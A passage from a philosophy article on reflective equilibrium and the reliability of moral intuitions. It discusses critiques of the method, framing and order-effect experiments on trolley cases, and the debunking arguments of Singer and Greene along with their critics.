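4. So we should give equally plausible intuitions of both kinds the same weight.

Equal weights are a reasonable place to start. By the time a person reaches wide equilibrium, however, she may have learned, for example, that her reaction to Footbridge depends partly on the physical act of pushing. The argument gives her no reason to keep the weights equal after that.

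### Bad starting points and radical changes

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that the judgments we feel confident of deserve our confidence. If they don't, making them coherent might only give us a coherent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath later described a person who judges that we are morally required to kill people at random. His judgment counts as a considered judgment if he passes Rawls's tests. According to Baumgaertner and Lassiter, Kelly and McGrath think we should start only from judgments that we are already justified in holding.

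Defenders of the method reply that we can't decide which judgments are justified before we have considered the relevant theories, because those theories disagree about what justifies a judgment. They also say that critics focus too much on a person's initial judgments and neglect how the person would revise them. The villager who abhors interracial marriage might reach a narrow equilibrium just by finding a principle about racial purity that fits his verdict. To reach a wide one, he would have to learn that the supposed biological facts behind this principle are false, consider the case for letting people marry whom they choose, and explain why his own marriage deserves protection and an interracial couple's doesn't. Many people in his position would change their minds.

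He might not change his, though. Knight compares such a person with a scientist so committed to creationism that he reaches absurd conclusions despite apparently following scientific procedure. Scanlon likewise says we can accept that someone has searched for equilibrium conscientiously without accepting that he is justified in believing what he ends up with. This is surely right about the villager, but it is a large concession. If a person can reach equilibrium and still lack justification, equilibrium isn't enough for justification, and we need some other account of what he lacks. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, also hold that a reflective equilibrium requires more than a coherent position.

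Other critics complain that the method is too conservative, because it lets people keep most of what they already believe. DePaul responded with a radical version in which initial judgments have no priority over later ones. A person who reads Marx or Nietzsche might undergo something like a religious conversion and give up nearly all her earlier moral beliefs. DePaul thought his version departed from the usual view, but Knight argues that it is close to what Rawls had in mind, since Rawls allowed that a person's sense of justice might shift radically. Catherine Elgin takes the more moderate position that we may give up any initial commitment but should have a reason for doing so.

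Both complaints are hard to answer at once. If Maya may abandon any initial judgment whenever a new outlook appeals to her more, nobody can accuse her of being too conservative, but her initial judgments do less to stop her from adopting a coherent fiction. If she has to stay close to them, they restrain her more, but so do any prejudices among them. In the formal model, this tradeoff depends on how much weight faithfulness gets. Elgin's position seems the most sensible, because it allows a conversion but requires the convert to explain what was wrong with her old judgments. Someone who came to oppose slavery could explain that she had never listened to slaves before.

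### Whether the method is empty

Peter Singer thinks that our different reactions to Switch and Footbridge are a product of evolution and deserve no weight. A defender of wide equilibrium can accept this and have Maya add Singer's theory to her background beliefs and revise her verdicts accordingly. The defender can respond in the same way to evidence that people's verdicts depend on the order in which they hear the cases. Singer complained that a method that can absorb any criticism in this way is "close to vacuous". Raz had similarly concluded in 1982 that if the method requires us to consider every argument about morality and about how to argue, we are back to doing philosophy in the usual way.

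Scanlon admitted that the charge is largely correct, but he pointed out that the method excludes two views. One is that we can start by treating some judgments or principles as already justified on some other basis. The other is that we may leave out a whole class of considered judgments from the beginning. A philosopher who thinks that only self-evident principles count, and that verdicts on cases never do, therefore disagrees with the method. She could reach that position through the search for equilibrium, but she could not assume it at the start.

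Knight adds that several critics have proposed real alternatives to reflective equilibrium. R. M. Hare, for example, tried to derive a method of moral reasoning from the logic of moral words, without relying on our moral convictions. It would be odd to call reflective equilibrium empty if Hare was rejecting it. Yet it may not require principles. The index of Rawls's *Political Liberalism* defines it as a state in which our judgments at all levels of generality are in line. On that definition, someone who believes there are no true moral principles could reach equilibrium by bringing her judgments about cases into agreement.

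So the method has some content, but it provides little guidance on a particular conflict. It requires Maya to take both her principle and her verdict on the looping track seriously, without specifying how much each should count. The formal model doesn't settle this either, because its results depend on the weights. Perhaps we should not expect more from a method this general. But when a philosopher tells us she has reached reflective equilibrium, we learn that she has been thorough, not whether she has weighed her judgments and principles well.

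### Consulting other people

Rawls and Daniels first described a method that one person can follow alone. This seems inadequate for a question such as what society owes to poor people, because other people have to live with the answer and may have different considered judgments. In his later work, Rawls hoped that people with different religions and philosophies would each reach their own equilibrium and all be able to accept the same political principles, possibly for different reasons. But the simulations suggest that we can't assume separate equilibria will overlap just because everyone has been careful.

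Other philosophers bring the public in earlier. As Knight explains, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them for their book *Disadvantage* (2007). They discussed their theory with the interviewees and revised it in response. Julian Savulescu and colleagues (2021) proposed a version of reflective equilibrium that uses survey data for decisions about controversial new technologies. A survey can reach many more people, but in an interview the philosopher can ask for reasons and check whether someone has misunderstood the question.

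Alice Baderin (2017) doubts that we should ask the public for theories. Many people have no general theory of justice, those who do may disagree, and their views don't divide neatly into the positions that philosophers argue about. She would use the public's judgments about particular cases and leave the theorising to philosophers. Her main reason is that verdicts test a principle better when they are independent of it. A philosopher who has defended a principle for twenty years may no longer be able to tell whether a verdict seems right to her or merely follows from her theory. Most people have never heard of the theory, so their verdicts can't come from it.

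Baderin's philosopher may still reject what the public thinks, but if she never changes her theory in response, she is not really using the method. Consulting the public in this way seems a good safeguard against philosophers who find only the intuitions they want. However, the public's verdicts may not be independent of one another, even if they are independent of the philosopher's theory. A survey of the village where everyone abhors interracial marriage would produce many verdicts with a single source.

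The public versions also make it harder to adjust judgments and principles to each other. When Maya's principle conflicts with her verdict on the looping track, she can reconsider both. A philosopher whose principle conflicts with survey answers can change the principle or discount the answers, but she cannot reconsider the respondents' verdicts for them. To learn what they would think after hearing her principle and the arguments for it, she would have to go back and ask them, as Wolff and de-Shalit could with the people they interviewed.

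## What experiments show about the stability of case judgments

The order in which Maya considers her cases can affect both the principles she ends up with and her verdicts on the cases. Psychologists usually test for such effects by randomly dividing people into two groups and giving both the same case, but varying something that should make no moral difference, such as the wording or which case comes first. If the groups give different verdicts, the psychologists have found a framing effect.

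### The argument from framing effects

Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that framing effects undermine the claim that moral intuitions can justify beliefs by themselves. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and we ought to know this, then those intuitions do not justify beliefs unless we can confirm them by inference.
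2. Intuitions are unreliable in any circumstances where framing affects them.
3. Framing affects moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know that it does.
5. So in those circumstances, our moral intuitions do not justify beliefs unless we can confirm them by inference.

Suppose a woman approves of turning the trolley when it is described as saving five people, but would have condemned the same act if it had been described as killing one. One of those verdicts must be wrong. Learning that her judgment depends on the wording gives her an undercutting defeater for whichever verdict she reached. Sinnott-Armstrong goes beyond step 5 and thinks the experiments make it reasonable to assign a large probability of error to moral intuitions in general, including untested ones.

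Step 2 is too strong. Schwitzgebel (2015) discusses a reply by Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood, who point out that order also affects perceptual judgments, yet we still trust our eyes. Demaree-Cotton therefore amends the step to say that intuitions are unreliable if framing is likely enough to determine them. Sinnott-Armstrong can accept this, but he then needs to show that the effects are large. The size we should tolerate may depend on the stakes, since a mistake about an imaginary trolley does less harm than one that breaks up a family.

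### Saving and killing

*Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (Petrinovich and O'Neill, 1996) is an early study of wording. Half of the participants read dilemmas that described the options in terms of killing, and the other half read the same dilemmas described in terms of saving. In Switch, people were more likely to agree with turning the trolley if the question mentioned saving the five than if it mentioned killing the one. Demaree-Cotton leaves this result out of her survey because agreeing with an action may not be the same as judging it morally right.

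Many later experiments use a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One group chooses between saving 200 people for certain and a gamble with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. The other group chooses between 400 people dying for certain and a gamble with a 1/3 chance that nobody dies and a 2/3 chance that all 600 do. Both groups face the same choice, but 72% of the first group took the certain option, compared with 22% of the second.

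*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments of this general kind, with 49,564 participants. In experiments where each person saw only one wording, the average effect was Cohen's *d* = 0.50, which means that the two groups' averages differed by half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, about 69% of the people who saw one wording would score above the average for the other, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect.

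The published studies probably exaggerate the effect, because small studies that find nothing often go unpublished. When McDonald and colleagues used a standard method to adjust for the missing studies, *d* fell to 0.22, which would lower the 69% to about 59%. The adjustment depends on guesses about how many studies are missing and what they found, so the true figure is uncertain, but the effect does not seem to disappear.

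However, most of this evidence concerns the disease problem. Of the 243 effects that the researchers classified by scenario, 116 came from the original problem and 91 from modified versions. The original also produced somewhat larger effects than the rest. So the analysis is good evidence about how people choose between gambles with other people's lives, but weaker evidence about cases like Transplant, which involve no gamble.

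Some philosophers and psychologists also doubt that the two wordings mean the same thing. David Mandel suggests that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. It would then be reasonable to prefer the certain option when the question is about saving and the gamble when it is about dying. This may explain part of the effect, but it is less plausible for people who know the problem well and know the numbers are meant to be exact.

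Changing the moral word in the question seems to matter less. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, asked people about 15 stories, using "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", and found only small differences between the words.

### Disgust from an unrelated source

Other experiments kept the case the same and changed the surroundings of the person judging it. In 2008, Simone Schnall, Haidt and others reported that people made harsher moral judgments when they could smell something foul. This seemed to fit Haidt's picture of people who condemn Julie and Mark but cannot say why. It also suggested that our moral verdicts might depend on things irrelevant to the case, such as the smell of the room.

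In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished experiments on such incidental disgust. The average effect was only *d* = 0.11, and it vanished when they corrected for publication bias. They thought flaws in many of the experiments had probably inflated the average. The claim that a bad smell makes people noticeably more severe therefore has little support. These experiments only concerned disgust at something other than the act being judged, so disgust at the act itself could still affect people's verdicts.

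### Whether philosophers do better

Ordinary participants might be swayed because they have never thought about trolleys before. Philosophers have, and several of them have suggested that their training makes their intuitions about cases more reliable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by giving philosophers and others pairs of cases in different orders. Schwitzgebel (2011) reports how many people rated the acts in Switch and Footbridge equally good or bad:

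| Group | Switch first | Footbridge first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who have just condemned pushing the man in Footbridge tend to judge turning the trolley in Switch more harshly as well. When Switch comes first, people are less willing to adjust their verdict on Footbridge to match. The order of the cases swayed the philosophers about as much as everyone else.

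Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tried to find philosophers who would resist the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all with PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch and one other case. For half, this was a version of Footbridge in which the victim is a hiker with a heavy backpack. For the rest, it was a trapdoor case, in which a lever drops someone into the path of a runaway boxcar. They rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The average ratings for philosophers and non-philosophers together were:

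| Case | Seen first | Seen second | Size of order effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Footbridge | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The average verdict on Switch moved from the good side of the scale to the bad side depending on the order of the cases, while Footbridge stayed on the bad side in either order. Philosophers again showed order effects about as large as those of other academics, and the study was probably large enough to detect even a fairly small difference.

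Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds after reading a case before answering. These participants spent about twice as long as the others and were less likely to rate the two acts the same, but the order still affected them just as much. The order effect was also no smaller among participants who already knew the cases, claimed expertise on them or claimed a stable opinion about them. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two acts the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. This shift was bigger than among the other philosophers, but the difference could be due to chance.

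Philosophers did no better than other academics on the disease problem either. When the options were worded in terms of people dying, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when they were worded in terms of people being saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

Horne and Livengood object that people may learn something from the first case. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man in front of a trolley may notice that turning a trolley towards a man also kills him, and reasonably think worse of turning it. Schwitzgebel replies that experts are unlikely to learn anything about such familiar cases during a short questionnaire. This seems right, but a better way to test the objection is to ask people about a general principle after they have seen both cases, because by then everyone has the same information.

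Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. In 2012, 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first said that it was, compared with 46% of those who had seen Footbridge first. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference in the opposite direction that chance could easily explain. So there is strong evidence that order affects philosophers' verdicts on Switch, but much weaker evidence that it then changes their principles.

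The philosopher Regina Rini finds it puzzling that order affects experts at all. If you asked Peter Singer about the drowning child, he would not need to consult his intuitions, because he would remember what he has been saying for decades. She suggests that the philosophers who were swayed may never have settled on an answer and would never base a theory on the ones they gave. The 2015 study was partly a response. About 40% of its philosophers said they had held a stable opinion about the trolley problem beforehand, and order affected them no less than the rest. Rini doubts that this is a good test, since few professionals like to describe their opinions as unstable. Schwitzgebel himself expects that people who have written several articles about trolleys would not be swayed, although he and Cushman found no level of expertise at which the effect shrank.

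Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann have since tested laypeople and expert ethicists for five kinds of bias, in a study they introduced in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. Some of the biases also affected the experts, though they did slightly better than laypeople in some cases. Philosophers therefore seem to have at best a small advantage when reacting to a case on a questionnaire. They may have a larger one when they spend years comparing cases and answering critics, but an experiment lasting a few minutes cannot test that.

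### How many people change their minds

Demaree-Cotton accepts that framing affects moral intuitions but argues that most of them survive it. In one of her examples, from an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man lies to a buyer about a defect in the car he is selling. Of the people who first read a version where the buyer was a stranger, 88% judged it worse to lie to a friend, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton infers from this 22-point difference that a person picked at random had a 78% chance of giving the same answer in either order. Across the significant effects in her survey, the average chance was 80%. Sinnott-Armstrong's example of too high a probability of error was 45%, so she thinks he has not shown that moral intuitions are too unreliable to justify beliefs.

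The difference between two groups does not show how many people would change their minds, however. It shows only the smallest number who could have. Suppose that 60% of people approve of an act when they read about saving and 40% approve when they read about killing. Here are two ways this could happen:

- Forty people in every hundred approve under either wording, forty disapprove under either wording, and twenty approve only when they read about saving. The wording determines the verdicts of 20%.
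- Sixty people in every hundred approve only when they read about saving, and the other forty approve only when they read about killing. The wording determines everyone's verdict.

The second possibility is extreme, but people do sometimes move in opposite directions. Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich (2013) asked philosophers about Switch. When the bystander was "you", 89% said that it was permissible to turn the trolley, but only 64% did when he was someone called John. In an earlier study, students had shown the opposite pattern, with 65% for "you" and 90% for John. In a survey of equal numbers of each, 77% would have said it was permissible under either wording, and the researchers would have found no effect at all. (Demaree-Cotton doubts that this change is morally irrelevant, because you know more about your own motives and abilities than about John's. But it still illustrates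 how an average can hide changes of mind.)

If exactly 20% of people would change their verdicts when a case is reworded, and people are equally likely to see either wording, then at least 10% of all verdicts are wrong, because those 20% will be wrong half the time. Some of the verdicts that stay the same may also be wrong, so the 20% figure doesn't show that intuitions are 80% reliable.

Several framing effects might also act on someone at once. If each of three had an independent 20% chance of determining her verdict, the chance that none did would be 0.8³, or about 51%. Demaree-Cotton considers this possibility and points out that nobody had investigated how such effects combine. The same people may be vulnerable to all of them, in which case everyone else's verdicts would be much more stable than this calculation implies.

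To find out who changes their mind, researchers need to ask the same people about both versions of a case. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the argument against the reliability of some moral judgments. However, people in such a study may remember their first answer and try to be consistent, which would make their intuitions look more stable than they are.

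Framing can also matter when nobody's verdict changes. Andow points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that it may affect how strong an intuition is. Someone might be certain that an act is wrong under one description and only inclined to think so under another. Her verdict is the same, but a philosopher who treats firm intuitions as much better evidence than weak ones would draw quite different conclusions from her two answers.

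### Trolleys around the world

Verdicts that stay the same when the wording changes might still vary from one society to another. In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues collected answers about Switch, Footbridge and the looping track from 70,000 people in 42 countries. In every country, people were most willing to sacrifice one person in Switch, less willing on the looping track and least willing in Footbridge, but approval rates for each sacrifice varied a good deal between countries. Approval was lower in countries where people find it harder to leave their friends and groups for new ones, perhaps because people there have more reason to avoid looking untrustworthy. The participants volunteered through a website, so those from different countries may have had more in common than the general populations of those countries do.

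In 2022, Bence Bago and colleagues published *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, for which they repeated some of Greene's experiments in 45 countries. People in Western, Eastern and Southern countries all objected more to a killing when the killer used his own muscles to push the victim. In the West, the use of muscle mattered more when the death was a means of saving five others than when it was a side effect. Evidence for this difference was inconclusive elsewhere.

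These results make it unlikely that judging Switch and Footbridge differently is a local custom, like the villager's abhorrence of interracial marriage. But a widespread reaction can still be mistaken. The use of one's own muscles is among the influences on moral judgment most likely to be universal, yet it is hard to see why it should make a killing worse. Awad and colleagues' results are better evidence about how human minds work than about whether the bystander may turn the trolley.

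Joshua Knobe reviewed a much wider range of evidence in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (2021). Early experiments had suggested that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as knowledge, for instance, but later ones mostly failed to find such differences. Knobe concluded that philosophical intuitions vary much less with people's backgrounds and circumstances than the early ones implied. His review is a good reason to doubt any single striking report of instability. However, much of his evidence concerns knowledge, free will and other topics outside ethics, and his conclusion describes only what usually happens. Order effects on Switch, which researchers have found many times, could be an exception. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) still describes order effects as well established in the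 psychology of moral decisions.

### Close calls and small contrasts

The verdict on Switch is one of the least stable. In a study by Alex Wiegmann and colleagues that Demaree-Cotton includes, the share of people who said the bystander should not turn the trolley rose from 32% when the most acceptable cases came first to 68% when the least acceptable cases came first. Each group had only 25 people, so the true difference could be much smaller, but the larger studies found a difference in the same direction. Anyone who uses Switch to refute a principle, as Thomson originally did, should therefore give the verdict less weight than its popularity suggests.

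The order of cases affects judgments about Footbridge less. Demaree-Cotton cites several experiments in which order made no significant difference to them, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found only a small effect in a much larger sample. But people can still disagree when the average is stable. In one of those experiments, 46% of people found pushing the man acceptable in one order and 48% in the other, so about half of them must have been wrong in either order.

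The judged difference between two cases can be even less stable than the verdicts on them. The trapdoor case and Switch differ in whether the victim's death is a means or a side effect, so philosophers could use the contrast to support the principle of double effect. When people rated the first case they saw, the trapdoor case came out 1.6 points worse than Switch on Schwitzgebel and Cushman's scale. When they rated the second, it came out only 0.1 points worse, probably because they were trying to be consistent with their earlier judgment. This is reasonable, but which verdict they adjusted depended on which case they saw first.

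Sager, in *Moral preference reversals*, describes six studies, with 719 participants, in which judging two acts together rather than separately could reverse which one people thought was worse. When people judged one act at a time, they thought it worse to kill someone directly to save many people than to kill someone indirectly to save a few, but when they judged the two acts together, they thought the indirect killing was worse. This may not be a bias, because seeing both acts makes it much easier to appreciate how many more people one of them saves. But it means that a philosopher cannot assume her readers would react to each case alone as they do to the two side by side.

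These experiments are much weaker evidence against the judgment that it is wrong to torture a child for fun. Researchers have mostly tested strange dilemmas with good arguments on both sides, where a small influence is most likely to change people's judgments. Demaree-Cotton notes that outside ethics, framing affects people's opinions less when they hold them strongly. She expects the same of everyday moral convictions, although she admits that this needs testing.

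Sinnott-Armstrong might reply that we are now using an inference from psychology to defend our judgment about torture, so the judgment is no longer justified by itself. Demaree-Cotton answers that ruling out a reason for doubt is different from providing support. Learning that framing hardly affects our judgments about torture removes one reason to distrust the intuition that torture is wrong, but it does not support that intuition.

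## Objections from the origins of intuitions and from the use of imagined cases

People in every country could share a moral judgment, and keep it however we worded the question, and it could still have nothing to do with the truth. Some critics of the method of cases therefore ask what produces our verdicts. A debunking argument tries to show that a judgment lacks support because what causes it has nothing to do with whether it is true. Debunking arguments in ethics usually go something like this:

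1. An act seems wrong to us because of some process, such as natural selection or a religious upbringing.
2. That process would have made the act seem wrong to us whether or not it was.
3. So the fact that the act seems wrong to us is no reason to believe that it is.

If step 2 is true, we have an undercutting defeater for the judgment.

Other critics object to the use of imagined cases. Some doubt that we can learn much about real life from cases in which surgeons never fail, and others think philosophers generalise too quickly from such examples.

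### Singer's argument from evolution

Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, argues that evolution explains much of ordinary morality. Genes that made parents favour their own children were more likely to spread, so most of us now feel that we owe more to our children than to strangers. Monkeys pick parasites off one another and may attack a monkey that takes the favour without returning it. Singer thinks our ideas of fairness, cheating and deserved punishment grew out of habits like this. He thinks that knowing where these intuitions came from should make us respect them less.

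His argument about the trolley cases goes roughly as follows:

1. We judge Switch and Footbridge differently because the thought of killing someone at close quarters arouses a strong emotion, while the thought of throwing a switch does not.
2. We have this emotion because, for most of our evolutionary history, people could only attack each other at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling.
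3. It makes no moral difference whether someone kills in a way that was possible a million years ago or in a way that became possible two hundred years ago.
4. So our different reactions give us no reason to think that the two cases differ morally.
5. One death is a lesser tragedy than five.
6. So unless the cases differ in some other way that matters, we should push the man as well as throw the switch.

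Steps 1 and 2 are claims about psychology and history, but steps 3 and 5 are moral claims, and Singer accepts that science could not establish them. The condition in step 6 also matters. Many philosophers think the cases differ in another way, because only the man on the bridge is a means of saving the five. Singer rejects this because most people approve of turning the trolley in the looping-track case, where the victim is also a means.

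### The 2001 imaging study

Singer's evidence for step 1 came from a study that Greene and his colleagues published in *Science* in 2001. They thought that emotion drives judgments like the refusal to push, which Greene calls characteristically deontological. (Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences.) They thought that characteristically consequentialist judgments, such as approval of turning the trolley, come from cooler processing, similar to what people use for abstract reasoning, and that this processing competes with emotion when both are active.

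*The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker 2009) describes the design. In the first experiment, nine people in a brain scanner read 14 "personal" moral dilemmas, 19 "impersonal" ones and 20 non-moral ones, such as whether to steer a turnip harvester down the path with more turnips. They had up to 46 seconds to read each dilemma and press a button for "appropriate" or "inappropriate". A second experiment gave nine more people 22 personal dilemmas. A dilemma counted as personal if the act would probably cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and would do more than deflect an existing threat onto them. Footbridge met this definition. The impersonal trolley case put the reader at the controls of the trolley, so the study did not test Switch, although Singer describes it as if it had.

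Personal dilemmas produced more activity in several brain areas associated with emotion, and impersonal ones in areas associated with reasoning and working memory. People who approved of the act in a personal dilemma took an average of 6.8 seconds to answer, compared with 5.0 for those who disapproved. Greene took this as a sign that those who approved had to overcome an emotional reaction first.

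The response times turned out to be misleading. Some of the personal dilemmas were hardly dilemmas at all. In one, a young architect considers pushing his unpleasant boss off a building just to be rid of him. Suppose ten people judge this case and Footbridge:

- In Footbridge, five approve and five disapprove, and everyone takes 7 seconds.
- In the architect's case, all ten disapprove after 3 seconds.

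The average time for approving is 7 seconds, and the average for disapproving is (5 × 7 + 10 × 3)/15, or about 4.3 seconds. Approving seems to take much longer, though nobody took longer to approve of an act than others took to disapprove of it. When Greene and his colleagues later left out cases like the architect's, they found no reliable difference. In *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (2010), a reply he describes as work in progress, Greene accepts that the 2001 response times did not support his theory.

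### What later experiments changed

Greene points out that his theory no longer depends on those response times. In a 2008 experiment that left out the misleading cases, a distracting task slowed people's consequentialist judgments but not their deontological ones. Other laboratories found that patients with damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion were more willing than other people to approve of acts like pushing the man. Berker replies that the distracting task did not reduce the number of consequentialist judgments, though the theory also seems to predict that it would, and that some of the patients also had damage to areas involved in reasoning. Activity in one of the areas associated with emotion also accompanied consequentialist answers to personal dilemmas, so the contrast between emotion and reasoning is less clear than it first seemed.

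Greene has given up the original definition of a personal dilemma, and a case from Kamm shows why. A trolley is heading for five people sitting on a giant revolving tray. You can save them by pushing the tray round, but the tray will hit and kill a bystander. This meets all the conditions for a personal dilemma, since pushing the tray creates a new threat, yet Kamm thinks you may push it. Berker also reports that Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel had five moral philosophers classify the dilemmas. A majority agreed that there was a choice between a deontological option and a consequentialist one in only 5 of the 19 personal dilemmas common to both experiments.

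Greene and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing moral buttons*, replaced the old definition with personal force. An act involves personal force if the agent's own muscles produce the force that hits the victim. They found that personal force and whether the harm is intended together affect people's judgments. This claim is clearer and better supported, but it explains less. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants condemned the trapdoor case more than Switch, at least when judging the first case they saw, even though working a lever involves no personal force against the victim. A dislike of shoving people does not explain that difference, though emotion might explain it in some other way.

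The wider theory remains controversial. Dale and Gawronski report in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* that many cognitive scientists have rejected it on empirical grounds.

### Whether the neuroscience matters

Berker's main objection would stand even if every experiment had worked perfectly. He considers several arguments from Greene's findings that we should distrust deontological intuitions. We can't dismiss these intuitions just because they come from emotion, since emotions might be a good way to notice what matters. We also can't dismiss them just by calling them the product of a crude mental shortcut. Psychologists can show that a shortcut in arithmetic goes wrong because they know the right answers, but moral philosophers disagree about what the right answers are.

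He thinks the best version of the argument is this:

1. Deontological intuitions respond to whether a harm is personal.
2. Whether a harm is personal is morally irrelevant.
3. So deontological intuitions respond to something morally irrelevant.
4. So we should discount them and rely on consequentialist intuitions instead.

Berker doubts step 1, because finding out exactly what these intuitions respond to may be as hard as solving the original trolley problem. If we did find out, step 2 might no longer seem true. A killer's distance from his victim seems irrelevant, but whether he creates a new threat to someone, which was part of Greene's first definition, seems much more relevant. Step 4 also doesn't follow, because a deontologist can say that consequentialist intuitions ignore something relevant, such as the fact that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss.

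Berker's main objection is that the argument does not depend on facts about the brain. It would be equally strong or weak if both sorts of judgment came from the same brain area. Step 2 is a moral judgment that we have to make for ourselves, and once we have made it, the scans give the argument no further support.

Greene replies with the example of juries in capital cases. Research suggests that a defendant's race affects the jury's decision. To conclude that some of these decisions are unfair, we also need the moral premise that race should not affect them, and the research does not support that premise. But the research still contributes to the conclusion, because we needed it to find out that the unfairness was happening.

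This is a good answer to the claim that science contributes nothing to the argument, but it leaves the point about neuroscience largely unanswered. We could learn what affects juries from court records, and we can learn that personal force affects people's verdicts by asking them about cases of pulling a lever and cases of shoving someone. Greene agrees that his theory is psychological and that brain scans are only one source of evidence for it.

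If research showed that race affects juries, we would worry most about verdicts that would have been different for a defendant of another race. Similarly, the research on personal force should make us worry most about verdicts that depend on personal force. We can change Transplant so that the surgeon presses a button and a machine removes the young man's organs. The surgeon's muscles no longer supply the force that kills him, but pressing the button seems hardly less wrong than using a scalpel. So even if personal force is morally irrelevant, that gives us little reason to give up the verdict on Transplant.

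### Greene's later arguments

Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, gives two further arguments, which Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, sets out and criticises. One concerns Joe and Jane, siblings who were separated as children, met as adults and fell in love. They take care not to have children with genetic diseases. Greene thinks that we should not condemn them if we feel inclined to do so only because of an emotional response that evolved to prevent birth defects, and have no other reason to condemn them.

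Lott objects that the evolutionary story adds nothing. If we can find something bad about what Joe and Jane are doing, we have grounds for condemning them wherever our feelings came from. If we can't, we should probably stop condemning them, and we didn't need to know anything about evolution to see that.

Lott's objection assumes that an inclination to condemn something is not itself a reason to think it wrong. A phenomenal conservative would disagree, and the evolutionary story could give her a reason to stop trusting the inclination. So the more weight someone gives to unexplained intuitions, the more closely she should examine where they came from.

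Greene's other argument compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode:

1. Automatic emotional responses mainly support deontological judgments, while conscious reasoning mainly supports consequentialist ones.
2. Automatic responses work well only if trial and error has shaped them, through our own experience, our culture or natural selection.
3. So when we lack enough experience of a kind of problem, we should rely less on automatic responses and more on reasoning.
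4. A problem is probably unfamiliar in this sense if it results from recent cultural changes, or if people disagree about it without disagreeing about the facts.
5. By this test, Footbridge and cases like it are unfamiliar.
6. So in such cases we should distrust the intuitions that support deontological judgments.

Greene says it would be a "cognitive miracle" if our instincts about unfamiliar problems were reliable. This argument partly avoids Berker's objection, because Greene now has to say only when a way of judging is likely to work, not which features of a case matter morally. He does the same in the later paper on how intuitions are trained.

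Step 5 is harder to reconcile with Singer's argument. Singer thinks we recoil from pushing the man because our ancestors often faced that kind of violence, whereas the situation in Switch is new. If so, our reaction to the shove is well trained, and we should be more suspicious of our lack of a strong reaction to the switch. Greene can answer that our ancestors rarely faced a shove that would save five lives, so the combination is unfamiliar even though the violence isn't. That seems right, but almost every hard case will combine familiar things in an unfamiliar way, and we would need to know which combinations matter.

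The test in step 4 is also only a rough guide. People still disagreed about slavery after thousands of years of experience with it, and many who condemned it by gut reaction were better judges than those who argued for it at length.

Greene expects the objection that deontological philosophers also reason a great deal. He answers that they mostly reason to justify what they already feel, and that whatever is distinctively deontological in their conclusions comes from those feelings. Some of them probably do reason this way. But a consequentialist's reasoning also needs starting points, and we can ask where those came from.

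### Whether utilitarian intuitions survive

Singer accepts that it may also be an intuition that one death is a lesser tragedy than five, but he calls this intuition a rational one and doubts that it comes from our evolutionary past. Natural selection favours concern for relatives and for people who can reciprocate far more than concern for strangers. He compares the intuition to Sidgwick's principle that nobody's good is more important than anyone else's from "the point of view of the Universe".

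Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer developed this answer in "The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason" (2012). They proposed three tests for an intuition. It should seem self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers should independently agree with it, and it should have no plausible explanation as the product of evolution or another process unrelated to truth. They think Sidgwick's principle passes. In their view, the ability to reason evolved because it was useful, but it also lets us discover truths that do not help us reproduce, such as those of advanced mathematics.

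One reply is that utilitarianism needs both impartiality and a claim about what is good for people, usually that pleasure is good and pain is bad. Guy Kahane has argued that this claim is easy to debunk on evolutionary grounds. An animal that didn't mind burning itself would not have left many descendants, so natural selection would have made us think pain bad whether or not it was. A utilitarian can answer that we know pain is bad from what it is like to be in pain. But I mostly learn from being in pain that I want it to stop. Concluding that everyone has reason to prevent it takes a further judgment, whose origins we can question too.

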